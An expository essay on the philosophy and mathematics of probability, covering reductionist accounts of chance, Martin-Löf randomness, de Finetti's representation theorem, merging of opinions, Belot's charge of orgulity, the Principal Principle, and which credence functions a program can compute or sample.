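Each view that reduces chances to events corresponds to a different choice of L. Belot's "super-determinism" makes each world its own law, and his "basic frequentism" gives a world the law of independent tosses that matches its limiting frequency. In his toy version of the Best System, a computable sequence is its own law, while an uncomputable sequence with a computable limiting frequency gets the law of independent tosses with that frequency.

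| World | Super-determinism | Basic frequentism | Toy Best System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101... | this sequence for certain | fair coin | this sequence for certain |
| Typical result of endless fair tosses | this sequence for certain | fair coin | fair coin |
| Uncomputable, and the frequency never settles | this sequence for certain | lawless | lawless |

The toy Best System allows only computable laws because a summary has to be finite. As Belot remarks, nobody can judge the merits of two infinite texts by ordinary scientific standards. (The same restriction causes difficulties for computable reasoners, as he goes on to prove.)

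In finite worlds, such theories allow a law to give positive probability to worlds where it doesn't hold. Suppose a world consists of ten coin tosses, and the fair-coin law holds exactly when five of them land heads. That law gives five heads a probability of 252/1024, or about 0.25, so it gives a probability of about 0.75 to worlds where it doesn't hold. Belot calls a law proper if it gives probability 1 to the set of worlds where it holds. The three theories in the table have only proper laws, but the obvious finite versions of frequentism and the Best System do not. A theory of propensities doesn't have this problem, because a fair coin remains fair even if it lands heads ten times in a row.

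The Best System account also has to give up part of the argument from stable frequencies. If the chance of 0.7 summarizes the tosses, it can't produce them, though it may still explain them as a general law explains its instances. And because the standards of simplicity and informativeness come from scientific practice, it is less clear that these chances existed before any reasoner did. The events did exist before then, and on this account they determine the chances once the standards are settled.

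### When one sequence counts as sampled from μ

Belot's toy theory also assigns the wrong law to some sequences. Writing each bit of a typical sequence of fair tosses twice gives a sequence that begins, for example, 00111100. This sequence is uncomputable and has a limiting frequency of one half, so the toy theory assigns it the fair coin, even though every second bit copies the one before. Belot notes that a more plausible version would require the sequence to be random relative to its law, and would also allow laws in which one state depends on the last. Such a version needs a definition of when a single sequence looks sampled from a measure.

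The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes a random process from a random product. A thousand tosses of a fair coin are a random process even if they all land heads, but the resulting sequence of heads is not a random product. "The sequence was sampled from μ" may therefore mean that a mechanism with the chances μ produced the sequence, or that the sequence has the irregularity typical of such a mechanism's output, and only the second can be a property of the sequence itself.

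The sequence 010101... has the frequency of 1s expected of a fair coin, but it isn't random. Von Mises proposed that, in addition to having the right frequency, no gambling system should work on a random sequence. A gambler chooses which tosses to bet on, and may use the position of a toss and all earlier results, but not the result of the toss itself. The frequency among the chosen tosses must be the same as in the whole sequence. The alternating sequence fails this test because a gambler who bets only after a 0 always gets a 1.

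Taken literally, however, the requirement excludes almost every sequence. Any list of positions counts as a selection rule, and for each sequence with infinitely many 1s, one such list picks out exactly the 1s. Alonzo Church, a founder of computability theory, repaired the definition in 1940. He argued that a system is of no use to a gambler who can't calculate it, and admitted only selection rules that a program can compute from the earlier results. The revised definition still excludes some sequences whose patterns are hard to see. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another gives 011011100101110111..., which contains every string of a given length equally often, but a program can work out the digit at any position and select only the 1s.

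Random sequences exist because there are only countably many programs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains, the tosses that a selection rule picks from a fair sequence are themselves fair, so the set of sequences in which a particular rule finds a bias has probability zero. The union of countably many such sets also has probability zero. With probability 1, therefore, no computable rule finds a bias in a sequence of fair tosses.

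Jean Ville found in 1939 that the definition was still too weak. For any countable set of selection rules, he constructed a sequence in which every subsequence the rules select has a limiting frequency of one half, but 1s outnumber 0s at every stage. Someone who bet the same amount on 1 each time would always be ahead, whereas in a typical sequence of fair tosses the lead changes infinitely often.

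Per Martin-Löf solved this problem in 1966 by replacing gambling systems with statistical tests. A statistician rejects a hypothesis at the 1 per cent level if the data fall in a set whose probability under that hypothesis is at most 1 per cent. Martin-Löf's tests do this at ever stricter levels. For a computable measure μ, a test is a program that lists finite strings for each whole number k. The sequences that begin with any of the strings listed for k must have a total probability of at most 2^−k under μ. The test rejects a sequence at level k if the sequence begins with one of those strings, and a sequence fails the test if it is rejected at every level. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it fails no test.

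For the fair coin, one test lists only the first k digits of 010101... for each k. This string has probability 2^−k, so the test is valid, and the alternating sequence fails it. The same construction works for any computable sequence, so no program can print a sequence that is random for a fair coin. But 010101... is random for the measure that gives it probability 1. Any set that contains it has probability 1 under this measure, so no test can reject it.

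Mathematicians can still define particular sequences that are random for a fair coin. Gregory Chaitin gave one example. Suppose a universal Turing machine reads its program bit by bit, and each bit comes from a fair coin. The probability that the machine eventually stops is a definite number, and its binary digits pass every test for the fair coin. Half of them are 1s, and so are half of those that follow a 0. The same digits fail a test for the 0.7 coin. For k = 10, this test lists all strings of at least 550 tosses with fewer than 60 per cent heads, whose total probability under the 0.7 coin is below 1/1024. For larger k, it starts at longer strings.

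Any sequence that is random by Martin-Löf's definition also meets the earlier requirements. Applying a computable selection rule and then a test amounts to another test, so a Martin-Löf random sequence has the right limiting frequency in every part that such a rule selects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on algorithmic randomness. The definition also excludes Ville's sequence. With probability 1, a mechanism with the chances μ produces a sequence that is random for μ, because each test rejects only a set of probability zero.

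The two senses of "sampled from μ" still differ. Chaitin's digits are random although no one tossed a coin to determine them, and the philosopher Thomas Icard remarks that a chance process can also produce something that isn't random. The definition also doesn't help with finite records. If we put a million 0s in front of a random sequence of fair tosses, the whole sequence is still random, but an agent that had seen only the first million bits would have good reason to doubt that.

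### Does the definition go in a circle?

Martin-Löf's definition of randomness assumes a probability measure μ, so using it to explain probability as frequency in a random sequence would be circular. Von Mises had avoided this by starting from the sequence and defining probability as the limiting frequency within it. His conditions for randomness refer only to limiting frequencies and selection rules, but Ville showed that they admit some sequences that should not count as random.

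Another approach measures randomness by the length of descriptions. A string is random to the extent that no short program prints it, and Icard notes that this makes no direct appeal to probability. Shen and his co-authors report that Schnorr, Levin and others connected this approach with Martin-Löf's in the 1970s. If programs mark their own end, an infinite sequence is random for the fair coin exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n, each program that prints the first n bits is at least n − c bits long. This definition still depends on the measure, because the n in n − c is specific to the fair coin. For another computable measure μ, one must replace that n with −log₂ μ(x), where x is the first n bits. For the 0.7 coin, this comes to about 0.88 bits per toss.

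The circularity matters only if the definition of randomness has to explain what a chance is. In a Martin-Löf test, μ is just a function on strings that satisfies two equations, and using it doesn't require claiming that it describes a mechanism. Belot's map L, or a theory of propensities, can then determine which of these functions gives the chances in a particular world. Randomness is a condition that a good candidate for the chance function should meet.

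This condition alone can't select μ. Suppose a sequence is random for the 0.7 coin, and let ξ again be the equal mixture of the 0.3 coin and the 0.7 coin. Any set has at most twice the probability under the 0.7 coin that it has under ξ, so a test for ξ becomes a test for the 0.7 coin once its first level is removed. The sequence passes every test for the 0.7 coin, so it also passes every test for ξ and is random for ξ too. Belot proves this for mixtures in general. Fit hardly separates the two either, because ξ always gives the observed string at least half the probability that the 0.7 coin gives it. A Best System theorist can prefer the 0.7 coin because it is the simpler law, while a propensity theorist would want to know whether somebody drew the coin from a bag.

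## Whether beliefs can do without chances

Someone who holds that every probability is a credence has to explain what people mean when they call the chance of heads unknown, since people who wonder about a coin's bias are not wondering about their own state of mind. In the two-coin case, they can treat 0.3 and 0.7 as conditional credences, because the agent is unsure which of two distinct coins is on the table. But people also speak of unknown chances when there is only one coin. In the 1930s, de Finetti found a way to keep this reasoning without assuming that the coin has a chance.

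### De Finetti's theorem

An agent's credences about a series of tosses are exchangeable if any two strings with the same numbers of heads and tails get the same credence. The mixture of the two coins is exchangeable. For example, it gives heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each a probability of 0.5 × 0.147 + 0.5 × 0.063 = 0.105. Exchangeable tosses need not be independent, since under this mixture one head makes another more likely.

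De Finetti's representation theorem applies to an agent whose credences are exchangeable for strings of every length. For such an agent, there is exactly one way to spread a total weight of 1 over the numbers θ between 0 and 1 so that every string x with h heads and t tails has the credence

P(x) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t w(dθ).

The right-hand side is the probability someone would calculate if they believed that the tosses were independent, each with the same unknown chance θ of landing heads, and if w gave their credences about θ. For the two coins, w assigns 0.5 to θ = 0.3 and 0.5 to θ = 0.7. Conditionalising P on new tosses has the same effect as updating w by Bayes' rule. An agent who merely thinks that order is irrelevant therefore reasons as if it were sampling from an unknown chance.

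Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches a proof that shows where θ comes from. Suppose the tosses are the start of a longer run of N tosses, and the agent knows that 70 per cent of the run are heads. Since the agent gives every order equal credence, the first tosses are like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. The agent's credence that the first two tosses are heads is 7/10 × 6/9 ≈ 0.467 for a run of 10 and about 0.488 for a run of 100. It approaches 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 as the run gets longer, because removing one ball makes less difference. Thus θ is the limit of the proportion of heads, and w describes the agent's credences about that limit.

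The best-known case is a uniform w, which gives all values of θ equal weight. The same credences can be described and updated without θ or any other reference to a chance. Each possible number of heads in n tosses has a credence of 1/(n + 1), and all orders with the same number of heads are equally credible. Suppose the agent has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. Seven heads had a credence of 1/11, divided equally among 120 orders, so the sequence the agent saw had a credence of 1/1,320. The same sequence followed by a head is one of 165 orders of 8 heads in 11 tosses, so it had a credence of 1/12 × 1/165 = 1/1,980. The credence in a head on the next toss is the second credence divided by the first, 1,320/1,980 = 8/12. After h heads in n tosses, it is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

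De Finetti's theorem can fail for a series that must end. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball and someone draws both, the two orders are equally credible and the agent is certain of one ball of each colour. No mixture of independent draws gives that result a probability above 0.5. The gap can be much larger when there are more than two possible outcomes. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, gives the example of an agent with exchangeable credences who is certain that N observations will be the numbers 1 to N in some order. Independent draws from a single distribution produce all N numbers with a probability of at most N!/N^N, which is about 0.6 per cent for N = 7. For infinite sequences, Vovk shows that any test that rejects exchangeability also rejects independent draws from a single distribution at the same level, and vice versa. De Finetti's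 agent must therefore treat its observations as the start of a series that could always continue.

### Chance as a pattern in credences

De Finetti concluded that chance does not exist. The blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* quotes his 1974 preface, in which he called the "objective" definitions of probability useless in themselves but valid as auxiliary devices. The theorem shows that someone can learn from frequencies, and make all the usual calculations, without believing in chances, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

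Schwarz also argues that believers in chance have trouble explaining why outcomes are evidence about chances. If God created a world by turning a dial to set the chance of heads and then deciding how each toss lands, any series of outcomes would be compatible with any setting except 0 or 1. If the setting and the outcomes are separate facts, it is unclear why 700 heads in a thousand tosses should be evidence of where the dial is set. On de Finetti's account there is no dial, and the rule for learning about θ follows from the symmetry of the agent's credences.

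Taken strictly, this account implies that radium atoms have no half-life, which few physicists would accept. Schwarz therefore develops a milder version that extends the agent's credences to pairs of an outcome and a value of θ. The agent with the two coins then gives a credence of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the statement "the coin has a chance of 0.7 and lands heads next". The agent can also reject the statement that chances would change if people's beliefs did. But suppose two scientists see the same data, and one concludes that radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds while the other concludes that it is 42 years. Schwarz wants to say that the second is objectively wrong, so he adds a requirement that rational priors meet some objective standard.

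The main objection is that exchangeability is a judgement about a physical set-up. Schwarz compares two series of 16 tosses with 8 heads each, one that alternates between heads and tails and one that looks irregular. An agent with exchangeable credences must give the same credence to heads on the next toss in both cases (9/18 by Laplace's rule). Most people would expect the alternation to continue. They would treat order as irrelevant only if they already thought that earlier tosses didn't affect later ones and that the coin stayed the same. This is close to thinking that each toss has the same chance of landing heads.

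A follower of de Finetti can reply that these are facts about metal and hands, and that one can state them without mentioning chances. Agents can also adopt other symmetries. An agent who thinks that each toss may depend on the one before can hold that a sequence's probability depends only on its first toss and the number of each kind of transition. A similar theorem then expresses the agent's beliefs as a mixture of chance processes with that kind of dependence. But the agent still needs a reason to choose one symmetry over another. Someone who believes in chances can explain the choice by the kind of process they expect, though they need a prior over processes, which is no easier to justify.

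Schwarz denies that ideally rational priors are exchangeable. He mentions the prior of Solomonoff induction, which favours sequences that short programs can produce and has very few symmetries. He expects symmetry in real agents for a practical reason. Fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, too many to store a separate credence for each. An agent that follows Laplace's rule needs to store only two numbers, both starting at 1. It adds 1 to the first after each head and to the second after each tail, so after 7 heads and 3 tails it has 8 and 4. He suggests that human brains do something similar, which would explain why chances seem real to people. Even if this conjecture about psychology is right, it leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to the stored numbers.

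### Merging of opinions

The theorems on learning seem to need a true environment μ. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one of the most general in 1962. If the agent's mixture ξ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ, then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between the conditional probabilities that ξ and μ give to future events shrinks to zero. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses the theorem to show that if a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture's class is true, the mixture learns to predict as well as that hypothesis.

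This works because, under the theorem's condition, the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) converges to a positive finite value with μ-probability 1. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by μ(b | x)/ξ(b | x), so once the ratio has nearly stopped moving, the two predictions must be almost equal. For the 0.7 coin and the equal mixture, the ratio starts at 1 and rises to 0.49/0.29 ≈ 1.69 after two heads. It can never exceed 2, because ξ gives the 0.7 coin half its weight.

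The condition is strict enough that even a uniform w fails it. An agent with a uniform w gives zero credence to the event that the proportion of heads tends to exactly 0.7, while the 0.7 coin gives that event probability 1. That credence stays at zero, so the agent's credences never fully merge with the chances. Its predictions for the next toss still approach 0.7, since (h + 1)/(n + 2) follows the observed frequency. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) surveys older results about when this kind of learning works. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, it works whenever the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the true chances. With infinitely many possible outcomes, most priors that do this fail to converge under most hypotheses, in a topological sense of "most", although some priors converge under all of them.

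On the sampling reading, μ is the process that generates the observations, and the theorem guarantees success except in cases that have no chance of happening. On the belief reading, μ is another agent's credence function, and "with μ-probability 1" means that this agent is certain that ξ's predictions will approach its own. Sterkenburg mentions this interpretation but does not pursue it. If each agent gives positive credence to every event that the other does, each is certain that they will come to agree.

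For example, one agent starts with equal weights on the two coins, and another gives 0.9 to the 0.3 coin. Their probabilities for heads are 0.5 and 0.34. If 14 of the first 20 tosses land heads, these rise to about 0.700 and 0.696. But one agent can expect agreement when the other does not. An agent who is certain that the coin is the 0.7 coin expects the first agent to come to agree with it. The first agent has a credence of only 0.5 that they will agree, because the certain agent will never change its view.

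Savage thought that agreement of this kind was all the objectivity that science needed. As Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) explain in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, he gave conditions under which the members of a community can be almost certain in advance that shared evidence will lead them to agree about the truth. This replaces the true environment with the community's expectations, so its members can agree and still predict badly. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, two agents who both consider order irrelevant will agree that the next toss has a probability of about 0.5 of landing heads, and will keep agreeing on this while someone who has noticed the pattern predicts every toss correctly.

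### Calibration and Belot's charge of orgulity

One way to compare credences with the world is to check whether it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7. A forecaster who passes this test for every probability is well calibrated. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, the statistician Dawid describes de Finetti's strong influence on him, but takes seriously the criticism that de Finetti's theory needs something further to be more than a branch of psychology. In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run.

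A coherent forecaster expects its errors to cancel out. If it gives rain a probability of 0.7, the forecast minus the outcome is −0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected error is then 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, whatever happened on earlier days. It is therefore certain that its average error will tend to zero over infinitely many days. This also holds for any infinite selection of days, as long as the rule that picks each day uses only information available before that day's outcome.

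The forecaster's certainty can be misplaced. Suppose a forecaster uses Laplace's rule for snow, and that it snows exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. The first forecast is 1/2, and the day is dry. The second is 1/3, and it snows. The next forecasts are 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and the weather keeps alternating, with snow on every day except those with a forecast of 1/2. The forecaster had zero credence in such a sequence, and it can never discover the pattern because it ignores order. Changing the prior doesn't remove the problem, because one can construct a sequence in the same way for any coherent forecaster.

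Belot argues that such failures are typical. He uses a topological notion of size, which can be defined equivalently by a game. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite block of bits. A set of sequences is large in this sense if the second player can guarantee that the result falls inside it. The sequences on which a given forecaster is badly calibrated form a large set, because on each turn the second player can add bits that contradict the forecasts until the average error is well away from zero.

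Belot's main example is an agent who sees a binary sequence one bit at a time and has to decide whether it eventually repeats, as the binary expansion of a rational number does. No finite amount of data can settle this. Belot considers agents for whom, after any data, some continuations would bring their credence in "it repeats" to at least 0.5 and others would take it below 0.5. An agent can meet this condition by dividing its credence between a fair coin and a list of all the repeating sequences. In each turn of the game, the second player adds a block of bits that brings the credence to at least 0.5 and another that takes it below 0.5. The agent therefore never stops changing its mind on a large set of sequences, although it was certain at the start that it would settle on the right answer.

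Belot objects that Bayesians are not allowed to admit that they could fail. Someone might choose a prior as the best available for a hard problem and still suspect that it will fail, but coherence requires them to give that possibility a credence of zero. Belot calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride. He does not blame Bayesians for the failure itself, since other methods that stay open to both answers fail in the same way.

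One reply is that topological size is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. In every turn, the second player can add enough heads to bring their proportion above 0.9 and then enough tails to bring it below 0.1, so the sequences in which the frequency never settles also form a large set. A person who knew for certain that a coin had a chance of 0.7 would give this set probability zero, and nobody would call that arrogant. Belot points out that every probability measure on these sequences gives probability zero to some large set. His complaint is that the sequences given probability zero in his examples matter to a question the agent is asking. The reply still weakens the charge considerably. Believing in chances would not help, because the chance function μ also gives probability zero to large sets.

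Belot denies that an agent may dismiss the sequences on which it would fail by calling them sceptical fantasies, because each is an ordinary possibility that observation would eventually distinguish from any rival. He also rejects a ban on priors that leave a question open after any finite amount of data. An astronomer might reasonably suspect that the motion of Saturn's moon Hyperion is chaotic, allow that it could be periodic in some very complicated way, and think that no finite record would settle the matter for good.

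Another reply gives up countable additivity, the axiom that the probability that one of an infinite series of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Adam Elga argued in 2016 that without it the convergence theorems can fail, so Bayesians may doubt their own success. De Finetti had rejected the axiom for other reasons. As *The subjective theory* recounts, he thought it odd that the axiom forbids giving all positive whole numbers the same probability.

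A simple case shows how this allows modesty but also exposes the agent to deception. A machine prints one positive whole number. The agent has a credence of 0.5 that the machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and prints the number of tosses, so that n has a probability of 2^−n. It has a credence of 0.5 that all numbers are equally likely, so that each has probability zero. Whichever number appears, only the coin hypothesis gave it a positive probability, so the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis. Before looking, it therefore has a credence of 0.5 that it will become certain of something false. In *Deceptive Credences* (2020), Gong and colleagues show that the modest credences proposed by Elga, and by Nielsen and Stewart, allow this kind of deception, and deny that such credences should be called modest.

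The agent is also open to an infinite Dutch book. It would sell a ticket on each number at a price equal to its credence in that number, collect 0.50 in total, and then have to pay 1.00 whichever number came up. Jon Williamson used such an argument in 1999 to defend countable additivity on the belief reading, provided that only a finite amount of money changes hands. Elga's reply therefore suits only someone who doesn't accept infinitely many bets as a test of coherence. Others can keep the axiom and regard the certainty as a feature of the model that doesn't determine how much an actual person should trust it.

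### Keeping both credence and chance

Ramsey accepted two concepts of probability, according to *The subjective theory*, one for degrees of belief and another for cases such as the decay of uranium. Dualists of this kind owe an account of how the two are related, and Lewis's Principal Principle of 1980 is the standard one. If Cr is a reasonable prior credence function, then

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

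where E is any admissible evidence, which means roughly evidence that bears on A only by bearing on its chance. Someone who is certain that a coin has a chance of 0.7 should have a credence of 0.7 in heads on the next toss, even if the last eight tosses all landed tails. If a reliable witness has already seen the coin land tails, that evidence is inadmissible and the principle doesn't apply. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the 0.7 coin and 0.1 in the 0.3 coin should have a credence of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 in heads.

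Coherence doesn't require credences to match known chances. A person can be certain that the chance of heads is 0.7 and still have a credence of 0.2 in heads without breaking the probability axioms. They would pay 0.80 for a ticket that returns 1.00 if the coin lands tails. Given the chances, they lose 0.50 on average, but they gain 0.20 whenever tails comes up, so no bookmaker can be sure of winning. The average loss can't justify the principle that credences should match known chances, because it only matters to someone who already lets chances guide their expectations. Dualists therefore have to accept the principle as a further norm of rationality or find another argument for it.

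De Finetti's followers get a version of the principle without adding a norm. In his theorem, the agent's credence in heads conditional on θ is θ by construction, because θ is only part of a way of representing the agent's credences about outcomes. The principle is hard to combine with accounts that reduce chances to events. Suppose a world contains only ten coin tosses, and its fair-coin law requires exactly five heads. Someone who is certain of the law and has seen the first five tosses land heads must be certain that the sixth will land tails, although the law gives heads a chance of 0.5. Schwarz notes that Lewis's Best System account faces this difficulty, which philosophers call the undermining problem.

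Quantum mechanics gives dualists a better case than coins do. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a forum post, defends de Finetti's approach for weather forecasts, medical trials and machine learning but largely leaves out quantum mechanics. When commenters objected, one of its authors agreed that the theorem doesn't rule out chances and only shows that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need them. Some versions of quantum mechanics, such as Everett's and Bohm's, are deterministic, but others, such as the collapse theory GRW, include chance as a fundamental part of the world. Someone who takes such a theory literally and thinks it might be true needs the Principal Principle, or something like it, to get from the theory to a credence about the next measurement.

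## What makes a belief function computable

An agent that runs on a machine can use only credences that a program can calculate. Credences can satisfy the probability axioms without being computable, so computability is a further condition on the agent's beliefs. A process that generates observations must be able to produce outcomes, but it doesn't have to calculate their probabilities.

### One program for every string

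A measure is computable if a single program can approximate the probability of any string to any requested precision. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* compares this to calculating π. A number is computable if some program can approximate it to any requested precision. Once a program has printed 3.1415, for example, we know π to within 0.0001, and each further digit makes that margin ten times smaller.

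If the tosses of a coin are independent, its measure is computable exactly when its chance of heads, θ, is a computable number. A program that evaluates the measure also calculates θ, since θ is the probability of the string consisting of one head. Conversely, a program that calculates θ can evaluate the measure. The probability of a string of n tosses is a product of n factors, each equal to θ or 1 − θ, and replacing θ with a fraction within δ of it changes the product by at most nδ. To find the probability of ten particular tosses to within 0.001, a program needs θ only to within 0.0001.

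Almost every real number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010, *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*). One example is Chaitin's probability that a universal machine stops. A coin with that bias would have definite chances, but no agent could calculate them to arbitrary precision.

A single program must also handle every string. Suppose bit n of a sequence is 1 if the nth program on some standard list eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 assigns 0 or 1 to every string, and both are computable numbers. But no single program can evaluate the measure, because it would solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

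Even an agent with a computable measure can't settle every comparison, such as whether ν(x) is greater than 0.5. If it is, a precise enough approximation will show this, but if ν(x) is exactly 0.5, no approximation can rule out that it is slightly more.

### Sampling and evaluating

A believer with measure ν has to evaluate it, which means calculating ν(x) for a given string x. A process only has to sample from ν, which means turning random bits into a sequence that begins with each string x with probability ν(x).

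A program can sample from the 0.7 coin using only a fair coin. In binary, 0.7 is 0.10110011..., with the block 0110 repeating after the first digit. The program compares random bits with these digits one by one and stops at the first difference. It prints heads if the random bit is 0 and tails if it is 1. Heads can come up only at positions where the digit of 0.7 is 1, so its total probability is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 + 1/256 + ... = 0.7. On average, the program uses two random bits. It would run forever if the random bits matched the digits at every position, but this has probability zero. Ackerman and colleagues show that some exception of this kind is unavoidable, because a program that stops on every possible sequence of random bits can only produce probabilities whose denominators are powers of 2.

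The general model of a sampler is a monotone machine. It reads an endless stream of random bits and writes output bits as it goes, without ever erasing one. Sterkenburg gives the probability that the output of a machine M begins with a string y as

λ_M(y) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of p, and the sum runs over every input p that makes M write y, possibly with more bits after it, when no shorter beginning of p does so.

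If M keeps writing with probability 1, then λ_M is a computable measure. To approximate λ_M(y), a program runs M for k steps on every possible input of k bits. It records the share of inputs for which the output begins with y, and the share for which the output agrees with y so far but is still too short. The second share shrinks to zero as k grows, so the program raises k until that share is below the tolerance. Conversely, a program that evaluates a computable measure ν can also sample from it. After each output string x, it chooses the next bit by comparing ν(1 | x) with random bits, as in the case of 0.7. Monotone machines that keep writing with probability 1 therefore sample exactly the computable measures.

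### Machines that may stop writing

Suppose a machine reads random bits in pairs. It writes 0 after 00 or 01, writes 1 after 10, and stops permanently after 11. Its output begins with 0 with probability 0.5 and with 1 with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.25 is the probability that it writes nothing. After writing any string, the machine again has a 0.25 chance of stopping before the next bit. For example, the output begins with 01 with probability 1/8, with 010 with probability 1/16 and with 011 with probability 1/32, so the probability that it stops right after 01 is 1/32. The probability that the machine writes at least ten bits is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

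These probabilities form a semimeasure, which satisfies

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

In this example, a program can calculate the missing probability exactly. This isn't always possible. Another machine might toss a fair coin until it lands heads, then run the nth program on the standard list, where n is the number of tosses. If that program stops, the machine writes 1s forever. The probability that its output begins with 1 is the sum of 2^−n over every n for which the nth program stops. If only programs 1 and 3 have stopped so far, this probability is at least 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. If program 2 stops after another million years, this lower bound rises by 0.25. No program can calculate bounds on the remaining error that shrink to zero, because they would solve the halting problem. Once the bound fell below 2^−n, an nth program that was still running could never stop.

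A function like this is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate it from below but gives no bound on the remaining error. Sterkenburg states the general result that monotone machines, including those that may stop writing, produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

The error can remain unbounded only if some probability is missing. If ν is a proper measure, a program can improve its approximations for all strings of length n until they add up to more than 1 − ε. Each approximation is then within ε of the true value, so ν is computable. Theorists accept the missing probability because a program can list all monotone machines, but can't pick out the ones that almost surely keep writing. (This is why Solomonoff's universal prior, which averages over the whole list, is a semimeasure.)

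On the sampling reading, the missing probability is the chance that the process produces no more output, but it is harder to interpret as a credence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the next bit will be 0 and 0.25 that it will be 1. If another bit is certain to come, the agent is open to a Dutch book, because these credences add up to less than 1. The agent can avoid this by assigning the remaining 0.25 to the possibility that the output has ended. But in general nobody could settle a bet on that, because however long they waited, the next bit might still arrive.

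### Fast sampling without fast evaluation

Sampling and evaluating are equivalent only if time doesn't matter. Drawing a sample takes one run of the sampler, but the method above computes an output's probability by running the sampler on all 2^k inputs, which is more than a quadrillion runs when k is 50. Cryptography suggests that no fast method works for every sampler.

A program counts as fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program computes it but none can reliably reverse it. More precisely, if someone picks a random string r of n bits and reveals f(r), the probability that any given polynomial-time program, even one that uses random bits, finds an input with that output must, for every c, fall below 1/n^c once n is large enough. Multiplying two large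 primes is a likely candidate, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

Ackerman and colleagues trace the relevant result to the theory of samplable distributions that Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby published in 1992. If f is one-way, no polynomial-time program can take a value f(r) and sample, with the right probabilities, from the strings that could have produced it. The same hypothesis implies that some distributions can be sampled in polynomial time but not evaluated. For example, a process that draws a random n-bit string r, prints f(r) and then prints r runs in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program could evaluate the probability that the output begins with any given string, one could use it to invert f. Given a value y, one would check whether y0 has a positive probability, keep the 0 if it does, and keep a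 1 otherwise. Repeating this for all n bits would produce an input that f maps to y, which contradicts the hypothesis that f is one-way. Approximating the probabilities to n + 2 binary digits would be enough, because they are all multiples of 2^−n.

The converse holds without any cryptographic assumption. A measure that can be evaluated in polynomial time can also be sampled in polynomial time, one bit at a time, with negligible error.

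Computing the conditional probabilities of a process's output can be harder than running the process. Suppose a process prints the product of two 1,000-digit primes and then the smaller prime. The product determines every later digit, so each possible next digit has a conditional probability of 0 or 1. No known method would find these probabilities on an ordinary computer within a human lifetime. A reasoner with limited time would do better to spread its credence over the possible digits, but this would violate the probability axioms, which require logical omniscience.

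### Countable additivity

Lopez-Wild answers de Finetti's objection to countable additivity by arguing that no program could represent the credences de Finetti wanted to allow, which treat all whole numbers alike. He considers an assignment that gives probability 0 to every finite set of whole numbers and 1 to every set that leaves out only finitely many. It is finitely additive (the probabilities of any two non-overlapping sets add up) but not countably additive, because each number has probability 0 and all of them together have probability 1.

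He argues, in essence, that a program has to answer before it has seen the whole set. The program can receive an infinite set only as an endless list of answers to the questions "Does it contain 0?", "Does it contain 1?" and so on. Suppose we give the program the set of all whole numbers and ask for its probability to within 0.25. The program must return at least 0.75 after reading finitely many answers, all of them yes. If it read a million answers, it would return the same value for the set of numbers below a million, which has probability 0. Countably additive credences can avoid this problem. If the number n has probability 2^−(n+1), the first ten answers determine the probability of any set to within 0.001.

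Lopez-Wild's theorem says that no computable measure on a countably generated algebra, which is a family of events built from a countable stock of basic ones, is merely finitely additive. This is too broad, because whether a measure is computable depends on how the events are described to the program. Take the family that contains only the finite sets of whole numbers and the sets that leave out finitely many. Each set can be described by a finite list and a mark that shows whether the list gives the members or the missing numbers. A program can read the mark and return 0 for the finite sets and 1 for the others, so de Finetti's assignment is computable on this family. The general proof wrongly assumes that if a growing series of sets fills out a set A, then any event inside A eventually lies inside one of them. A growing series of finite sets can fill out the whole numbers, for example,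 but none of those sets contains all the even numbers.

The argument still holds for agents that receive events as infinite lists, but an agent that only predicts bits doesn't need it. No event about finitely many bits is a union of infinitely many disjoint nonempty events of the same kind, so any function that satisfies ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1) extends to a countably additive measure.

### From comparisons to numbers

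People who can't put a number on their belief that it will rain can often still say whether they find rain more likely than another event. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild gives an algorithm that turns such comparisons into a computable measure.

Coin tosses can be used to measure a person's credence. For someone who regards a coin as fair, three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes. If they find rain more likely than any five of these outcomes together but less likely than any six, their credence in rain lies between 0.625 and 0.75. A fourth toss halves the width of this interval, and ten tosses locate the credence to within about 0.001.

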